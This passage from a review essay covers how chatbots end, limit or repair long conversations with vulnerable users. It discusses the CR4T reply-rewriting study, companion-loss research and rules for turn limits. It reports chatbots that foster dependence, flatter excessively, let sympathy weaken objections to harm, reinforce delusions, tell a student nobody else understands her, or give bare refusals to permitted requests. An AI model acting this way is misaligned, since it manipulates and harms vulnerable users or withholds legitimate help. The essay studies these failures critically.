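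Their remedy, the *Compassionate Completion Standard*, replaces the sudden refusal with ten steps. The chatbot explains its limits before anything has gone wrong. When a safety rule applies, it acknowledges the person's feelings, explains the rule in plain language, and offers at least two safe options, such as a grounding exercise or help drafting a message to a friend. It says the limit comes from its design and isn't the user's fault. Finally, it helps plan the next step and checks that the plan suits the person.

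Much of this is sensible, and an explanation that doesn't blame the user is easy to add. But the sequence takes several more turns, all conducted by the same model, which may already have drifted. Some of the sample lines also raise concerns about dependence. In one, the chatbot talks about what is "safe for both of us", as if it were in danger too, and in another it looks forward to the user's return. These lines might affect a person who spends 14 hours a day with a chatbot in the same way as the farewells companion apps use to keep users from leaving.

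Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, make a similar comparison with therapists who end treatment badly. They suggest that some form of continued access may be better than even a well-planned complete ending. That is a reasonable starting point for the mental health programs they discuss, which are designed to help, but it would be a poor one for a conversation in which the chatbot is reinforcing a delusion. This paper is also conceptual, so the two together offer one plausible hypothesis with very little data to support it.

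### Repairing a conversation instead of ending it

When the problem is a particular reply, software can try to replace it and let the conversation continue. In *CR4T*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for teenagers, checking each reply before the user sees it. If the reply is unsafe or a bare refusal, a language model rewrites it according to the kind of risk. For example, it removes any detail about methods from a reply about self-harm and adds some encouragement to seek support.

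An and colleagues tested the system on 2,052 replies by four models to 513 prompts, most of them from collections of risky questions that a young person might ask. The checks flagged 262 replies, 237 as refusals and 25 as unsafe. Rewriting turned 177 of the 262, or 68 percent, into replies that were both safe and helpful enough not to count as refusals. It succeeded with 21 of the 29 flagged replies about self-harm and mental health. The success rate ranged from 96 percent for Qwen to 34 percent for Llama.

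Rewriting only the replies that failed a check worked better than rewriting all of them. When the system rewrote every reply, Llama's refusal rate rose from 17 to 25 percent.

Software and other language models did all the scoring, and no teenager took part. Every refusal also counted as a failure, though refusing may have been right for some of these prompts. The test covered only single replies, so both checks could miss a sentence that is harmful only because of the fifty turns before it. For example, the tutoring chatbot's claim at turn 52 that nobody else understands the student is neither a refusal nor obviously unsafe. If a monitor did catch it, rewriting the reply would remove the claim without cutting her off.

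Conversations can also go wrong when they are left open. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues tested popular chatbots with simulated users who discussed morally difficult situations and became steadily more hostile. The chatbots mostly stayed polite, but they grew repetitive, lectured the user, or let sympathy weaken their objections to harmful behaviour. These failures became more common as the conversations went on. The script made the users more provocative at each stage, so the provocation may explain the increase just as well as the length of the conversation does.

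Repair also depends on noticing that something has gone wrong. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) distinguishes a breakdown in a task, such as a voice assistant misunderstanding a request, from a *relational rupture*, in which a person no longer feels understood. Ruptures typically show none of the surface errors that existing methods detect. People usually repair task breakdowns themselves by rephrasing until the system understands, but a student who feels rejected may not try again.

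### Distress at an ending and harm from continuing

People's distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show that keeping it would have been good for them. In the blackjack experiment, students who had to take a break reported stronger cravings, but those cravings weren't evidence that they needed to keep playing. The people most upset by an ending are likely to be the most attached, and they may include those most harmed by continued use.

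GPT-4o wrote most of the messages in the Stanford logs of people who reported psychological harm, and it was also the model that users begged OpenAI to bring back. Do and colleagues rate the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering as low in disruption to the relationship, and the model's removal as high. Both ratings fit their definition of disruption, which is based on whether the relationship can continue. A company that used only this scale to judge a planned change would miss any harm the relationship itself was causing.

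Evidence on continued use is mixed. Do and colleagues cite experiments in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and a longer trial in which heavier chatbot use went with more loneliness and dependence. Lonelier people may chat more, so the second finding doesn't settle whether continued use helps or harms either. Their own study follows the forums for 14 days after each event, which is long enough to capture the shock of losing a companion but far too short to show whether users who lost one in November had more friends by spring.

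Losing a companion for good is also very different from reaching a turn limit. A programmer whose session closes after 30 turns can continue in another and has no reason to grieve. The difference is smaller for someone who believes that the companion exists in one particular conversation. One of Lai's users wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", and another person might feel the same about a context cleared by a reset. The studies of companion loss therefore indicate a risk for a small group of very attached users, but they probably exaggerate the harm to everyone else.

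### Rules for ending a chat

Advance notice has the most direct support, but only from one experiment with 26 people. Do and colleagues found no immediate benefit from good notice, and Soulmate's users grieved despite a week's notice. Still, a turn limit makes notice easy to give, because the end of the session is set from the first message. At turn 25 of 30, the app could show the student that five turns remain. A classifier can't give this notice because it doesn't predict when it will be triggered. With notice, though, the student might rush to bring up what matters most to her at turn 29.

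The case for giving a reason is weaker and rests on Ni and Yang's argument and on Lai's finding that people protest about their rights when they feel forced. The wording of the reason probably matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who blamed the platform for a change tended to picture their companion as trapped behind the platform's restrictions, and looked for ways around them. A message that a safety rule has blocked the chat could encourage the same reaction. The tutoring company could instead explain that the chatbot's answers get less reliable in long conversations, which is true and doesn't suggest that the student did anything wrong.

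The evidence on whether saved conversations help users is mixed. In Do and colleagues' study, practical help, which included exporting conversations, was associated with less loneliness. But the user caught in the "cyclical sequence of pain" had a complete archive, and pasting an old conversation into a new session can bring back the drift. An app could avoid much of this problem by letting the student keep and read the old conversation without loading it into the model's context. She would still have her worked equations and could copy out the step that confused her.

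None of these studies tested referring users to a person. The user who left by following strict rules believed that other people's support had mattered most, and Do and colleagues' ratings counted mental health support as practical help, but neither isolates the effect of that support. The rule still doesn't need much evidence, because it is hard to see how giving a student a counsellor's name and working hours could do harm. A helpline number that the student has already dismissed three times is a weaker form of referral.

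An exception for users in crisis has the least evidence behind it. No study here compared people whose chat ended during a crisis with people whose chat continued, and such a study would be hard to run ethically. But the argument for the exception is perhaps the strongest, because making it by mistake usually adds only a few turns of conversation, whereas cutting off the wrong person could lead to their death. Claude already has such an exception.

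That reasoning fails if the chatbot's replies are the danger. The exception should therefore suspend only the forced ending, so that the app can still withhold a reply, rewrite it or bring in someone else. This is another case of the fail-operational problem, in which a service has to keep running without the part that has failed. With a limit of 30 turns and an exception for distress, the student could keep talking about her parents and reach turn 52, where only a safeguard that reads the chatbot's replies could catch what it tells her.
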